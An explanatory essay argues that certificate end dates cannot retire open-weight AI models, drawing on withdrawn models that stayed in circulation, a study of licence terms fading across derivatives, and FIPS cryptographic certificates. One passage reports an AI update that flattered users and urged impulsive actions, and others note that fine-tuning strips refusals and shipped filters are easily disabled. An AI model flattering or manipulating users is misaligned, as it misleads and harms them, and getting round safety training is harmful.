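# Why certificate expiry cannot retire open-weight AI models

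## What a validity period does, and why published weights escape it

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can run on their own computers by downloading its weights, the numbers it learned in training. In certification, an independent body checks a product against stated requirements and issues a written finding, usually with an end date. Legislators and standards bodies are now extending certification, including end dates, to AI. The end date is effective for most products because someone has to stop selling, hosting or using the product when it passes. It is not effective for open-weight models because, after publication, other people hold working copies that neither the developer nor the certifier can take back.

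### What a certificate attests, and why it has a date

*Conformity assessment* (2020), published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, supplies the usual vocabulary. Certifying a product means issuing a statement that it has met specified requirements, which can come from a regulation, a standard or a technical specification. The body that issues the statement must be independent of the supplier and have no interest in the product as a user. ISO and IEC note that the statement does not by itself give anyone a contractual or legal guarantee. A certificate is therefore evidence, and it constrains a product only when something else requires the certificate, such as a law that bans sale without one or a buyer who insists on seeing one.

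Evidence about a product can go out of date because the manufacturer alters the product, the standards body raises its requirements, or the threats to an unaltered product grow. Growing threats were the reason Common Criteria, an international scheme under which laboratories test the security of IT products, stopped issuing certificates that ran indefinitely. From June 2019 it limited their validity, to five years by default. The scheme's development board, the CCDB, explained in *Certificate validity* (2021) that attackers learn new methods, and that a buyer looking at an old certificate had no way to judge whether the product was still suitable.

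In the board's view, a certificate is technically valid only at the moment of issue, because nobody can predict new attacks. The five-year period is "administrative validity", a compromise between what certification bodies and businesses need. When it ends, the certificate moves from the list of certified products to an archive, unless a re-assessment against current attack methods has renewed it. The board also warned that readers cannot tell from the list or the archive whether a product is still available.

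Some certification schemes set no expiry date. PSA Certified, which certifies the security of chips and connected devices, says in its notice *Certificate Validity* that its certificates never expire, but that readers should have less confidence in a certificate as it ages. Each certificate names the exact hardware and software versions that the laboratory examined. A design change that could affect security, or news of a relevant vulnerability, should prompt a review.

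Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency sets time limits for some certificates but not others in its guidance on ships' equipment, *Period of validity for a UK certificate of conformity* (2023). A certificate for a type of equipment lasts at most five years. A certificate for a manufacturer's quality system lasts three years, or five at the assessor's discretion, with audits no more than a year apart. Certificates based on checks of the finished items have no time limit. The difference makes sense because an expiry date suits a permission to keep producing, while a finished item has already been inspected and handed over. A published file of weights is more like the finished item than the production line.

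Expiry is also different from suspension, withdrawal and recall, and "withdrawal" has two meanings. ISO and IEC use it to mean that a certifier revokes its own statement, while suspension is a temporary restriction of that statement. In the European Union's AI Act, *Article 3* uses "withdrawal" for the product itself, to mean keeping an AI system that is in the supply chain off the market. The same article defines recall as getting a system back from the organisations that use it, taking it out of service, or disabling its use.

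| Event | Who acts | What ends | Copies already in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Nobody; a date passes | The time for which others may rely on the certificate | Unaffected |
| Suspension | The certifier | Reliance on the certificate, for a while | Unaffected |
| Withdrawal of a certificate | The certifier | The certificate | Unaffected |
| Deprecation | The provider, by announcement | Support for a model, or access to it on the provider's servers | Hosted use can end; downloaded copies keep running |
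| Withdrawal of a product | The provider or distributors, sometimes under orders | Further supply | Unaffected |
| Recall | The provider, usually with users' help | Use | Returned or disabled, if the recall succeeds |

### How an end date takes a product out of use

When a certificate lapses, the product goes out of use only if people act on the lapse. The provider has to stop supplying it, distributors have to stop passing it on, and users have to stop using it or lose access.

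Car approvals are an example of how the links work. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), an authority approves a type of vehicle, and every car of that type relies on the approval. The authority must check a passenger-car type again seven years after the last update to its file. The approval becomes invalid if the type fails that check, if new requirements become mandatory and the type cannot meet the conditions for an extension, or if the authority withdraws it. It also becomes invalid when the manufacturer permanently stops production, although cars already built can still go on the road unless a new requirement prevents it. New requirements apply when a car is sold, registered or put into service, so a manufacturer, a dealer and a buyer each face them at one of these points.

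All of those points come before a car's first journey, though. A car already on the road stays in use until it rusts, breaks down or costs too much to repair. Wear causes much of the retirement that people credit to expiry dates, but model weights do not wear out.

A hosted model, by contrast, runs only on its provider's servers. Users send requests over the internet and receive answers, but never possess the model. Cutting off supply is enough to retire the model, because both its distribution and its use end when the provider stops serving it.

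OpenAI demonstrated this in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timetable. The company finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday staff could see the model was misbehaving, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a provider gives a model ahead of the user's words. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and required no action from users.

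No certificate had expired, but the rollback shows what a hosted model's provider could do if one did. That power matters because it let OpenAI correct a fault that its assessment before launch had missed. Most of the checks had looked good, the company had no launch test for sycophancy, and it released the model even though some expert testers felt it was "slightly off".

### What changes when anyone can download the weights

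*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on release policy for open-weight models, describes weights as the numerical parameters that define a model's behaviour. They hold what the model has learned, so anyone who has them can reuse, modify or adapt the model. Developers often withhold the training data and code, so "open-weight" is usually a more accurate label than "open source".

Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Once a model's weights are published, anyone can copy them by downloading a file. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, which has 117 billion parameters, in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b* page for developers directs them to Hugging Face, a website that stores model weights for download, and notes that the model fits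 on a single H100, a data-centre chip. The chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the file would fit on many laptops' disks, even if the laptops could not run the model at a useful speed. The licence allows commercial use and modification, and the copyright permission it grants cannot be revoked.

Someone who has the file can copy it to other machines, compress it, merge it with another model, or fine-tune it, meaning train it further on data they choose. Fine-tuning usually costs much less than the original training. The result is a derivative, which its maker can upload under a new name, and none of these steps requires contact with OpenAI.

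*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares the release of gpt-oss-120b with the GPT-4o update. OpenAI could reverse the update but not the release, and when the paper was written, gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. That figure is a poor measure of how many people have the model, since one organisation may download the same file many times and other people get it from a colleague or another site. But the contrast does not depend on the exact number. If users had found a similar fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have published corrected weights and asked people to switch, and probably many would have, but the faulty version would still have worked for everyone who kept it.

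Withholding supply fails because users already have the weights. If OpenAI deleted its own copy of gpt-oss-120b from the hub, existing users would be unaffected. The *gpt-oss model card*, published with the release, acknowledges that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass their refusals, and that OpenAI would be unable to add safeguards afterwards "or to revoke access". For that reason, OpenAI tested deliberately corrupted versions before publishing the models.

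Controlling distribution works a little better. A hub can remove a model, and Bengio and colleagues count this as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, who may not find another copy. But a motivated person can still get the model if someone has rehosted it or stored it locally, as people have done with several models after their makers withdrew them. Anyone who has the weights can share them, so a hub's refusal to host a model reduces access but doesn't end it.

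Once someone has downloaded a model, the provider has no account to close and no server through which to refuse requests. The provider can ship filters with the weights to catch harmful requests, but Casper and colleagues call these trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. They also point out that nobody can monitor the use of downloaded models centrally. A provider therefore does not know whom to notify when something goes wrong. The host of a closed model can fix it for everyone at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model has to hope that users install the new version.

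Some users will still stop using a model when its certificate expires. A hospital may well do so if it has to show its auditor a valid certificate. The expiry affects the hospital because of that obligation, and it has no effect on an identical copy held by someone without one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) also notes that the largest open-weight models need a lot of hardware and skill to run. Many people will therefore use them through a hosting company or on rented machines, and a rule can bind the businesses that provide these services.

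Derivatives cause a different problem, which begins well before any expiry date. An assessment body examines a particular version of a model, and its findings may not hold for a fine-tuned derivative. According to Tse and colleagues, fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's safety training without anyone intending it. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. The original's certificate can therefore still be valid while a large share of the models people run have never been assessed.

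Bengio and colleagues write, "Once released, model weights cannot be recalled." That seems right under the AI Act's definition of recall, because nobody can bring back, take out of service or disable every copy. A developer that keeps its weights private can still publish them later, but it cannot make them private again once it has published them.

### Why some users want a model nobody can switch off

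The loss of control that troubles a certifier is why many users choose an open-weight model. Someone who runs a model on their own machine can keep medical records or client files off a third party's servers and work without a reliable internet connection. Speakers of a minority language can adapt a model to their needs, even if its developer never thought to, for a small fraction of the cost of training one.

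Published weights also help outside scrutiny, because some research into how a model works internally needs direct access to the weights, which a hosted service does not normally give. Casper and colleagues say that the release of R1, by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, allowed independent safety research on a model near the frontier. Bengio and colleagues note that having more people examine a model makes it more likely that someone finds a serious flaw, but does not guarantee it. Because published weights are permanent, a researcher can also repeat an experiment on exactly the same weights years later, when a hosted model may have changed or disappeared.

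Openness also makes users less dependent on a small number of providers, which Tse and colleagues list among its main advantages. Their framework comes from the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes weights and so has a commercial interest in this claim, but the advantage is real. The users whom OpenAI moved back to an older GPT-4o in April 2025 were probably glad of the change, but they had no say in it, and a provider can use the same power to end a service that a business relies on. Any mechanism that let a provider disable downloaded copies when a certificate expired would also let it disable them over a price dispute or a change of strategy, so people who chose open weights to avoid that risk would have good reason to refuse it.

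## Models that stayed in circulation after their makers withdrew them

In 2023 and 2024, Meta, Microsoft and the AI company Runway each tried to withdraw a model that outsiders already had. Meta was responding to a leak, Microsoft had skipped a safety test, and Runway said it was retiring old research software. No certificates were involved, but the companies did roughly what a provider would do if one expired, by deleting the official copy or asking websites to delete other people's copies. Copies of all three models were still on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026.

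### LLaMA, leaked in March 2023

On 24 February 2023, Meta began offering the weights of LLaMA, the first of its language models under that name, only to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. A week later, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, a link to the whole package appeared on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, in which users fetch pieces of a file from one another, so Meta had no central server to shut down. Other users soon put copies on Hugging Face and on GitHub, a site for sharing software.

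Meta sent takedown notices, and GitHub's public record includes one that a contractor for Meta (2023) sent on 20 March, a little over two weeks after the leak. The contractor objected to a repository, llama-dl, for hosting the models or helping people to download them, and to its forks, the copies that other GitHub users had made. Because the contractor alleged that most of the forks also infringed Meta's copyright, GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. The notice had no effect on BitTorrent.

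An unofficial copy of the smallest version, with 7 billion parameters, is still on Hugging Face. Its uploader asks people to use it only if Meta has granted them access and they have lost their own copy or had trouble converting it. In February 2025 the *llama-7b* page showed 193,615 downloads in the previous month. It also listed 17 fine-tuned versions and 590 adapters, small add-on files that change how a model behaves. By June 2026 the monthly figure was 189,033, about 2% lower, although Meta had released several newer generations of Llama by then. As with gpt-oss-120b, downloads are a poor measure of the number of users, but demand for the file has hardly changed.

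### WizardLM-2, withdrawn in April 2024

A team at Microsoft Research Asia announced WizardLM-2, a family of language models, on 15 April 2024, and Microsoft removed it from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours. In a statement on 16 April, which Android Authority reproduces, the team apologised and said it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, a required check for abusive or otherwise harmful output. An employee whose account appears in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* said Microsoft's policy required its Deployment Safety Board to approve any model before publication.

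The model spread within a few hours. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had already downloaded it and put it back on both sites. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone redistribute the files and gives the owner no general right to withdraw that permission. One of the re-uploads, Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, had 9,808 downloads in the month before July 2026. That is a small number compared with LLaMA's, but this version has 141 billion parameters, too many for an ordinary computer to run. Hosting companies also offered the model, and Featherless' *WizardLM-2 8x22B* (2024) page was still up in May 2026.

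OctoAI, another hosting company, put WizardLM-2 on its service straight after the launch and kept it there when Microsoft withdrew it. It then had Vijil, a firm that evaluates AI models, run a version of the test that Microsoft's team had missed, using 9,900 prompts. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* gives the model a score of 98.33 out of 100, where higher means less toxic, against 89.46 for the base model that Microsoft's team had built it from. It also gives 92.93 for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, an older fine-tuned model, but the nine category results for that model average 98.5, so it was probably about level with WizardLM-2.

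Nothing in the results suggests that WizardLM-2 was unusually toxic, though OctoAI was selling access to the model, Vijil was selling tests, and toxicity is only one kind of hazard.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5, removed in August 2024

Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model, in 2022. Stability AI, which had funded the work, asked Hugging Face to take the model down, calling it a leak of Stability's intellectual property. Hugging Face flagged the page as disputed and waited for a formal request. Stability's lawyers then reversed their position, and Hugging Face closed the matter, according to the Hugging Face discussion thread *Legal issue(s)*.

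The more serious complaint came in December 2023, when researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found that LAION, a huge index of online images that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5, contained links to sexual abuse images of children. They also identified the model, which had only light filtering, as the most popular one for generating explicit imagery. Runway removed it from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024. The next day the company called the removal a "planned deprecation of research models and code", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

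It is not clear that Runway had planned the removal for long. David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked the company only days earlier why the model was still public. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), an article by safety experts who had been pressing the hosting sites, treats the removal as a response to their questions. Hugging Face told them it had not taken the model down itself.

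IEEE Spectrum reports that the model was downloaded more than 6 million times from Hugging Face in the month before Runway removed it. Other users soon restored it to the site. One community copy there, which its uploaders labelled "Legacy deprecated" and last updated on 7 September 2024, had 2.36 million downloads in November 2025, on a counter that covers roughly a month. The removal may explain some of this fall of about 60%, but better image generators had appeared in the meantime and some users had gone to other copies, so the effect of the removal cannot be determined from these two figures.

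Other copies of Stable Diffusion v1.5 remained available after Runway deleted its page. Civitai, a hub for image models, still hosted the model and hundreds of derivatives, and told the IEEE Spectrum writers that it would act only on evidence of misuse. An archive copy, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, was online in July 2026, and a mirror of Runway's page, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, was online in August. Users could also run the model without downloading it. In January 2026 Replicate, a paid hosting service, was running it for about five cents per run and still listed Runway's deleted page as its source.

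### Removing a model from a hub and ending its licence

For most users, Runway's deletion was a minor nuisance. On Hugging Face's forum, aki0327 reported getting an error page instead of the model and asked staff to reset the licence agreement. Another user replied that the repository was gone and gave the address of a copy. Programs that fetch a model automatically also fail when its address disappears, until someone edits the address. That could retire a model from unmaintained software, but any active user can make the change in minutes.

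Runway and Microsoft deleted only their own pages, and Hugging Face let other people upload the files again. The models' survival is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a hub refused every copy. Such a refusal could have a large effect. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) described Hugging Face as a potential "chokepoint" for AI policy when the site held about 300,000 repositories, and it now holds more than two million.

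When one hub bans a model, users can move its files to another. Civitai, under pressure from payment companies, banned models made to imitate real people, often for nonconsensual pornography. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. A ban would have to cover every large hub to prevent this, and users could still share the files over BitTorrent.

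A licence binds the person who holds the weights. Under the Llama 3 licence, as summarised by ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' terms, Meta can end a user's rights for any breach, and the user must then delete the model and its derivatives. A business that depends on its reputation will probably obey, and some hobby projects do too. When Meta sent a legal notice to Heretic, an open-source project that distributed modified Llama models, the project removed them from every repository it controlled, according to AI-RADAR's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*. But Heretic also opened a mirror on a German code-hosting site and began working on ways to keep its models available without relying on any one service.

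A provider could write a licence that ends on the same day as the certificate, but it would struggle to enforce that date against users it cannot trace. People who downloaded LLaMA through BitTorrent had never accepted Meta's licence, so Meta had no agreement to end, only a copyright claim against people it could not identify. WizardLM-2's licence, Apache 2.0, has no end date. Some countries make it a crime to possess certain models, which gives holders a stronger reason to delete them, but a private licence cannot make possession a crime.

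### How conditions disappear from one derivative to the next

Re-uploads of these three models are easy to recognise because the uploaders kept the names, but derivatives are harder to trace. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) arranged 1.86 million models on Hugging Face into family trees, each starting from a base model and branching into the models people had made from it. Someone who downloads a model several branches down may not know which company trained the original, let alone what conditions that company set.

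Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how quickly licence terms that restrict a model's use stop being visible. The Llama 4 licence in ScanCode LicenseDB, for example, forbids users to generate spam or impersonate someone without consent. When a developer fine-tunes a model, the new weights automatically keep most of the old model's abilities. The restrictions stay visible only if that developer, and each later one, writes them on the new model's page.

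The researchers collected the details of all 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025. To reconstruct the family trees, they wrote software that looked for the name of a parent model in each page's data fields, description and title. It found 1,033,781 links between models. Measured against GPT-5's annotations of a sample of 417 repositories, about 94% of the links were correct, and the software missed about 6% of the true ones. It also wrongly assigned a parent to about three in ten of the models that had none.

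A second program looked for restrictions by searching licence texts for words of prohibition, named harms and the titles of well-known responsible-use licences. Xu and colleagues checked it against 200 licences that a person and a language model had each labelled. It was right 96% of the time when it reported a restriction, and it found 91% of the restrictions present. They then traced the 133,812 descendants of the 1,916 models that had licence restrictions and were at the top of a family tree, for up to ten steps.

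The restrictions vanished fast. The share of derivatives that still displayed them fell by half every 1.31 steps, on a curve that fits the data closely. If *h* is the number of steps from the original model, the share is roughly

2^(−*h*/1.31).

By this formula, 59% of direct derivatives still show a restriction, falling to 35% after two steps and 7% after five. The decline was broadly similar for models descended from Llama, Mistral and Qwen.

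An absent restriction could mean that the developer chose a looser licence or simply wrote nothing. Xu and colleagues therefore also asked how often an outsider could work out from public pages which terms apply. They counted a model as undecidable if it had no recognisable licence information, if one of its ancestors had none, or if it merged restricted and unrestricted models without enough evidence to settle the conflict. With *M* for the share of models with missing information and *A* for the share with ambiguous information, the auditable share at step *h* is

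*D*(*h*) = 1 − (*M*(*h*) + *A*(*h*)).

This share was 0.38 after one step. It was sometimes above 0.5 between the second and fourth steps, then fell to 0.26 at the sixth and 0.09 at the seventh. The researchers define the "governance horizon" as the first step at which the share drops to 0.20 or below, which is the seventh. The cut-off is a choice, but lowering it to 0.10 leaves the horizon at seven, and raising it to 0.30 brings it to six.

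The first step from an original model to a derivative matters more for certification than the seventh, because most derivatives are only a few steps from their original. Among direct derivatives, 62% lacked enough public information to determine which terms applied.

Merging models loosened the licence terms a little further. When developers merged restricted models with unrestricted ones, 6.6% of the merged models carried a permissive licence, compared with 4.5% when all the parent models were restricted. The difference is small, and the age of the models may explain part of it.

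To see whether open sharing always has this effect, Xu and colleagues looked at PyPI, the main library of Python software packages, where each package has a machine-readable list of the others it needs. They started from packages under the GPL, a licence that requires people who distribute modified versions to keep them open, and scored how strict the licences were at each dependency step away. The average fell from 1.00 to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 up to the fifth. The early drop was about as steep as for AI models, but the later steps differed, which the researchers attribute to PyPI's explicit records. That is plausible, but they scored the strictness of licences here rather than the presence of a restriction, and a package that relies on another is not a modified copy of it.

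They also simulated rules that a hub could adopt. In one, the hub gave each unlabelled model the strictest terms among its parents. The horizon did not move when the rule covered fewer than half of the unlabelled models, and it moved reliably only when the rule covered nearly all of them. Requiring developers to declare a licence worked better, raising the horizon to an average of 8.5 steps at 50% enforcement and 19.8 at 75%. Inheritance did less because many models have no ancestor with a stated licence and so have no terms to inherit. The simulation marked these models as restricted by default, which gives every model a clear status but may not match what the original developer wanted.

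Xu and colleagues did not study certificates. Their results come from a single hub at a single time, and a restriction can remain legally binding after it has vanished from a web page. But a certificate's end date would probably appear in the same places as a licence, and so would disappear in the same way. News of an early withdrawal would be even less likely to appear on a derivative's page. The derivative's developer can copy the licence along with the weights, but a withdrawal may come a year later, when that developer has stopped updating the page. Xu and colleagues recommend recording a model's ancestry in a register or in the weights themselves, though they describe the methods as immature.

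### Whether people stop using old models anyway

Expiry dates might seem unnecessary because AI models improve so quickly that users will leave an old model for a better one long before its certificate runs out. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) lends this some support. It tracks the use of language models in research by their age since release and concludes that their lifespans are getting shorter. If harm depends mainly on how many people use a model, falling use would prevent much of the harm that expiry is meant to prevent, without anyone having to act.

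The paper defines a model's lifespan as how long its use stays above half of its peak. If a model appeared in 1,000 papers a month at its peak, its lifespan would end when it fell to 500 a month. Lifespans measured this way can shrink even while many people keep using the models.

*Ollama in the Wild* (2026) scanned the internet for exposed servers running Ollama, a program that lets people use open-weight models on their own hardware. The scan found Llama 3 and Mistral models under their default names on 360 of 362 days, even though individual servers came and went quickly. Old versions of the Ollama software also remained common long after newer ones came out. The scan missed private machines and recorded which models were installed, not how much people used them.

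*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) examined requests to hosted services for open-weight models. It found that DeepSeek's older V3 and R1 models, counted together, still received the most requests, ahead of the newer V3.2. The data do not follow individual customers over time, so they cannot show how slowly people switch. But the paper suggests that a business may stay with an older model because it has already tested the model in its own application, tuned its instructions and controlled its costs, and would have to repeat much of that work with a new one.

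Researchers also keep old models to repeat experiments, and *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that this is impossible once a provider has retired a closed model. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) counted 14,723 papers that relied on at least one closed model deprecated by June 2026, which was 72% of the papers using closed models from major providers. Of those 14,723 papers, 7,067 used at least one model that the provider had shut down altogether. Most of the experiments had probably finished by then, so the figures are a poor guide to current use, but they indicate how much research becomes hard to check when a provider can retire a model. The same study found at least one open-weight model in more than half of recent language-model papers, with Meta's models, mostly Llama, in 15,126 of them.

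These users are mostly harmless. A certifier has more reason to worry about the few who want an old model because of its faults. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is the clearest case. Stability AI says it filtered the training data for its later models and added safeguards against abuse imagery, which gives anyone who wants to produce such images a reason to keep using the old version. These people may account for a tiny part of the 2.36 million downloads, so the total could fall by another 90% without any of them giving up the old version.

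Obsolescence does more to reduce the risk from a withdrawn model when the danger comes from the model's ability, for instance at finding security flaws in software. An attacker will usually prefer the most capable model available, so the risk moves to the newer model and an expired certificate on the weaker one hardly matters. When the danger comes from weak safeguards or bad training data, better protection in newer models can make the old one more attractive to the people the withdrawal was meant to stop.

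## Expired FIPS certificates for free cryptographic software

The United States and Canada run a programme that has for years issued expiring certificates for free cryptographic software, which encrypts data, checks digital signatures and generates keys. Anyone can copy this software, nobody can recall it, and an old version runs just as well after its certificate expires. The expiry dates still have an effect because US federal agencies must use validated cryptography and their suppliers want to keep selling to them.

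### What a validation covers

FIPS 140 is a US federal standard for cryptographic modules, which are the chips, devices or software that perform encryption. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the validation programme jointly with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, according to NIST's overview, *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*. An accredited laboratory tests each module, and the two agencies review its report before they issue a certificate. They have validated more than 5,000 modules since the programme began, and over 1,000 of those validations were active in April 2026. The current version of the standard, FIPS 140-3, replaces FIPS 140-2.

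OpenSSL is a free library that many programs use to encrypt their internet connections. Its developers seek validation only for the FIPS provider, a separate module containing the cryptography that needs it. People can combine this module with a newer version of the rest of the library.

NIST's *Certificate #4282*, which dates from August 2022, shows how narrow a validation is. It covers versions 3.0.8 and 3.0.9 of the provider and lists the machines used in testing: a Dell Inspiron 7591 under four operating systems, and two Mac minis. Hurst (2026) points out in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* that running the same module on a different operating-system kernel falls outside the tested configuration. The programme's rules sometimes let the vendor or user vouch for the module on the new kernel, but no laboratory has tested it there.

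Changing the code has a bigger effect, because the changed version has no validation. OpenSSL's *README-FIPS* tells anyone who needs a validated module to build it only from versions with valid certificates. Even a security fix counts as a change. Version 3.0.9 fixed a low-severity flaw that could let an attacker disrupt the module on some ARM processors. OpenSSL (2024) explains that the project had to submit the fixed version for validation. NIST added it to the certificate in January 2024 but kept 3.0.8 on it, so an agency could keep running the flawed version and still meet the standard.

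Validated software therefore tends to lag behind the latest release. In version 3.1.2, which OpenSSL (2025) announced as validated for five years, the time taken to compute one common type of digital signature can leak information about the secret key. OpenSSL's *CVEs and the FIPS provider* lists the flaw as fixed in version 3.1.8, but in August 2026 the certificate still covered only 3.1.2. OpenSSL advises users not to make such signatures with the module where an attacker could be running software in the same data centre.

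New features also have to wait for certification. In April 2025, OpenSSL released methods designed to resist quantum computers. A module containing them received its certificate in November 2026, about 19 months later by Hurst's count.

### The active, historical and revoked lists

A newly validated module goes on NIST's active list for five years, or for two if it went through a faster interim process introduced to reduce a backlog. The list a module is on determines what a federal agency may do with it.

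| List | Usual reason | New federal systems | Existing federal systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | A current validation | Allowed | Allowed |
| Historical | The end date has passed, or the module uses a method NIST no longer approves | Agencies should not include it | Agencies may keep using it, and buy more, after weighing the risk |
| Revoked | A security flaw, or false information in the application | Not allowed | Not allowed |

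When NIST announced the five-year limit in 2015, to take effect in February 2017, it told agencies not to use the historical list for procurement. NIST's *Validated Modules* now says that agencies can buy historical modules for legacy systems. NIST may have relaxed the rule because agencies often can't replace one component of an old system without replacing others.

A module can also move to the historical list before its certificate expires. NIST set 1 July 2022 as the date for moving modules that used certain older methods of agreeing secret keys, however recent their certificates. When a module moves to the list, any module that relies on it for some of its functions moves at the same time.

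Revocation is for more serious problems. Under NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025), the two agencies and the laboratory investigate a reported flaw, and the agencies then revoke the validation, add a warning to the module's entry, or do nothing. If they revoke it, federal agencies must stop using the module, because NIST regards data encrypted with unvalidated cryptography as unprotected plain text.

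Neither listing changes how the software runs. A copy of OpenSSL whose certificate had been revoked would still encrypt files for anyone who kept it, including a federal agency that ignored the rule.

### The end of FIPS 140-2 in September 2026

Most certificates expire one at a time, but NIST set a common date for all those still active under the old standard, FIPS 140-2. They would count for new systems until 21 September 2026 and then move to the historical list. OpenSSL had two of them, both covering versions 3.0.8 and 3.0.9.

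The change appears to have happened on schedule. NIST's overview still gave the planned date in April 2026, and *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026), an article published on 21 September and updated two days later, gives 21 September as the date of the change.

Roughly 450 certificates may have moved, but this is a crude estimate. The *NIST CMVP Data API*, an unofficial copy of the database, listed about 1,070 active modules in spring 2026. FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for US federal use, counted 614 full validations under FIPS 140-3 in July, which leaves about 450 under the old standard. The counts come from different months, and FedRAMP's may omit interim validations, in which case fewer certificates moved.

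Little changed for an agency already running one of these modules. It may keep the module in existing systems, and NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* says the programme still supports buying more copies for those systems. NIST advises agencies to keep using FIPS 140-2 modules until replacements are available. In July, 285 modules were under review for FIPS 140-3 and another 234 were in laboratory testing, which meant many suppliers did not yet have a validated replacement to offer.

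FedRAMP let cloud providers in that position switch to a module that already had a FIPS 140-3 certificate, stay on the historical one, or move early to a new version still awaiting approval. Either of the last two counts as a risk that the provider must record as an open vulnerability, so an expired certificate has much the same consequence as a pending one.

Defence contractors also have to satisfy auditors. Allison writes in *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux* that the modules keep running but that a historical certificate is weaker evidence in an audit. Allison works for CIQ, a Linux company with a commercial interest in persuading contractors to upgrade, but NIST's advice against using historical modules in new systems supports the point.

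Expiry affected even users who had never dealt with the government. OpenSSL promises to assess and fix newly found flaws in a validated module only until its certificate's end date, and its policy rules out extensions. Anyone running version 3.0.9 on 22 September had the same file as the day before, but could no longer count on its developers to assess or fix new flaws.

### Why the date matters to buyers

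A procurement officer usually cannot judge whether cryptographic code is sound, but can easily check the list. NIST recommends asking the vendor for a signed letter with the certificate number, then comparing the product's version and operating environment with the entry. If the entry is historical, someone at the agency has to decide whether to accept the risk, even if it is historical only because its end date has passed and nobody has reported a flaw.

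Expiry also puts pressure on suppliers, because a vendor whose only module is historical will struggle to get into new federal systems. This is probably a large part of why the OpenSSL Corporation pays for validations of a product it gives away. The company aims to always have at least two validated modules with overlapping dates, so customers can move to the newer one before the older one expires.

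The check works less well when the module is built into another product. Hurst describes programs that contain their own copies of OpenSSL, sometimes in several versions. Updating the computer's copy doesn't change the copies inside these programs, and a buyer without the source code depends on the manufacturer to say which version does the encryption.

Buyers of validated products may not use them as validated, either. In *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026), 808bits reports that a sales engineer at a hardware vendor said over 90% of customers for the vendor's FIPS-enabled devices turned off the FIPS mode. This is one person's remark about one company, but it fits a system that checks purchases more closely than daily use. 808bits still thinks buyers are sensible to refuse products without validation.

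### How far the comparison with AI models goes

A certifier could copy much of this system for open-weight models. It could certify one exact file of weights, publish a checksum so that buyers can confirm they have that file, and move the entry to a historical list after five years. A fine-tuned version would not be certified, just as an edited OpenSSL module is not. The scheme would also need the backing of a large buyer or a law, as EU law backs certificates for AI systems.

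Losing the certificate after any change would burden model users much more, though. Few people have a reason to edit a cryptographic module, because they want it to perform standard calculations correctly and OpenSSL supplies the fixes. But many people choose open weights so that they can change them, and under the FIPS rule every fine-tuned version would need its own assessment or go without a certificate.

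The FIPS programme has shortcuts for some cases. A developer that fixes a known vulnerability can have the new version added to an existing certificate, and a vendor that wants a certificate in its own name can reuse OpenSSL's if it leaves the module unchanged. The first shortcut is reasonable because reviewers can see which lines of code changed and retest what they affect. Fine-tuning can change weights throughout a model, and nobody can tell from the new weights how its behaviour will change. Since even harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals, a certifier would struggle to justify a short retest of a fine-tuned model.

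Cryptographic modules are also easier for laboratories to test than language models. An encryption algorithm has one correct output for a given key and input, so a tester can compare the module's output with known results. Testers have no such results for most of what people ask a language model to do, so a certificate for a model would be weaker evidence even on the day it was issued.

Cryptographic software is a poor comparison for open-weight models mainly because of who gets hurt. A weak cryptographic module mainly harms the organisation that relies on it and the people whose records that organisation holds. A federal agency that follows the list is protecting its own data, so it benefits from the rule it has to obey. Someone who runs an expired copy of OpenSSL at home mostly endangers themselves.

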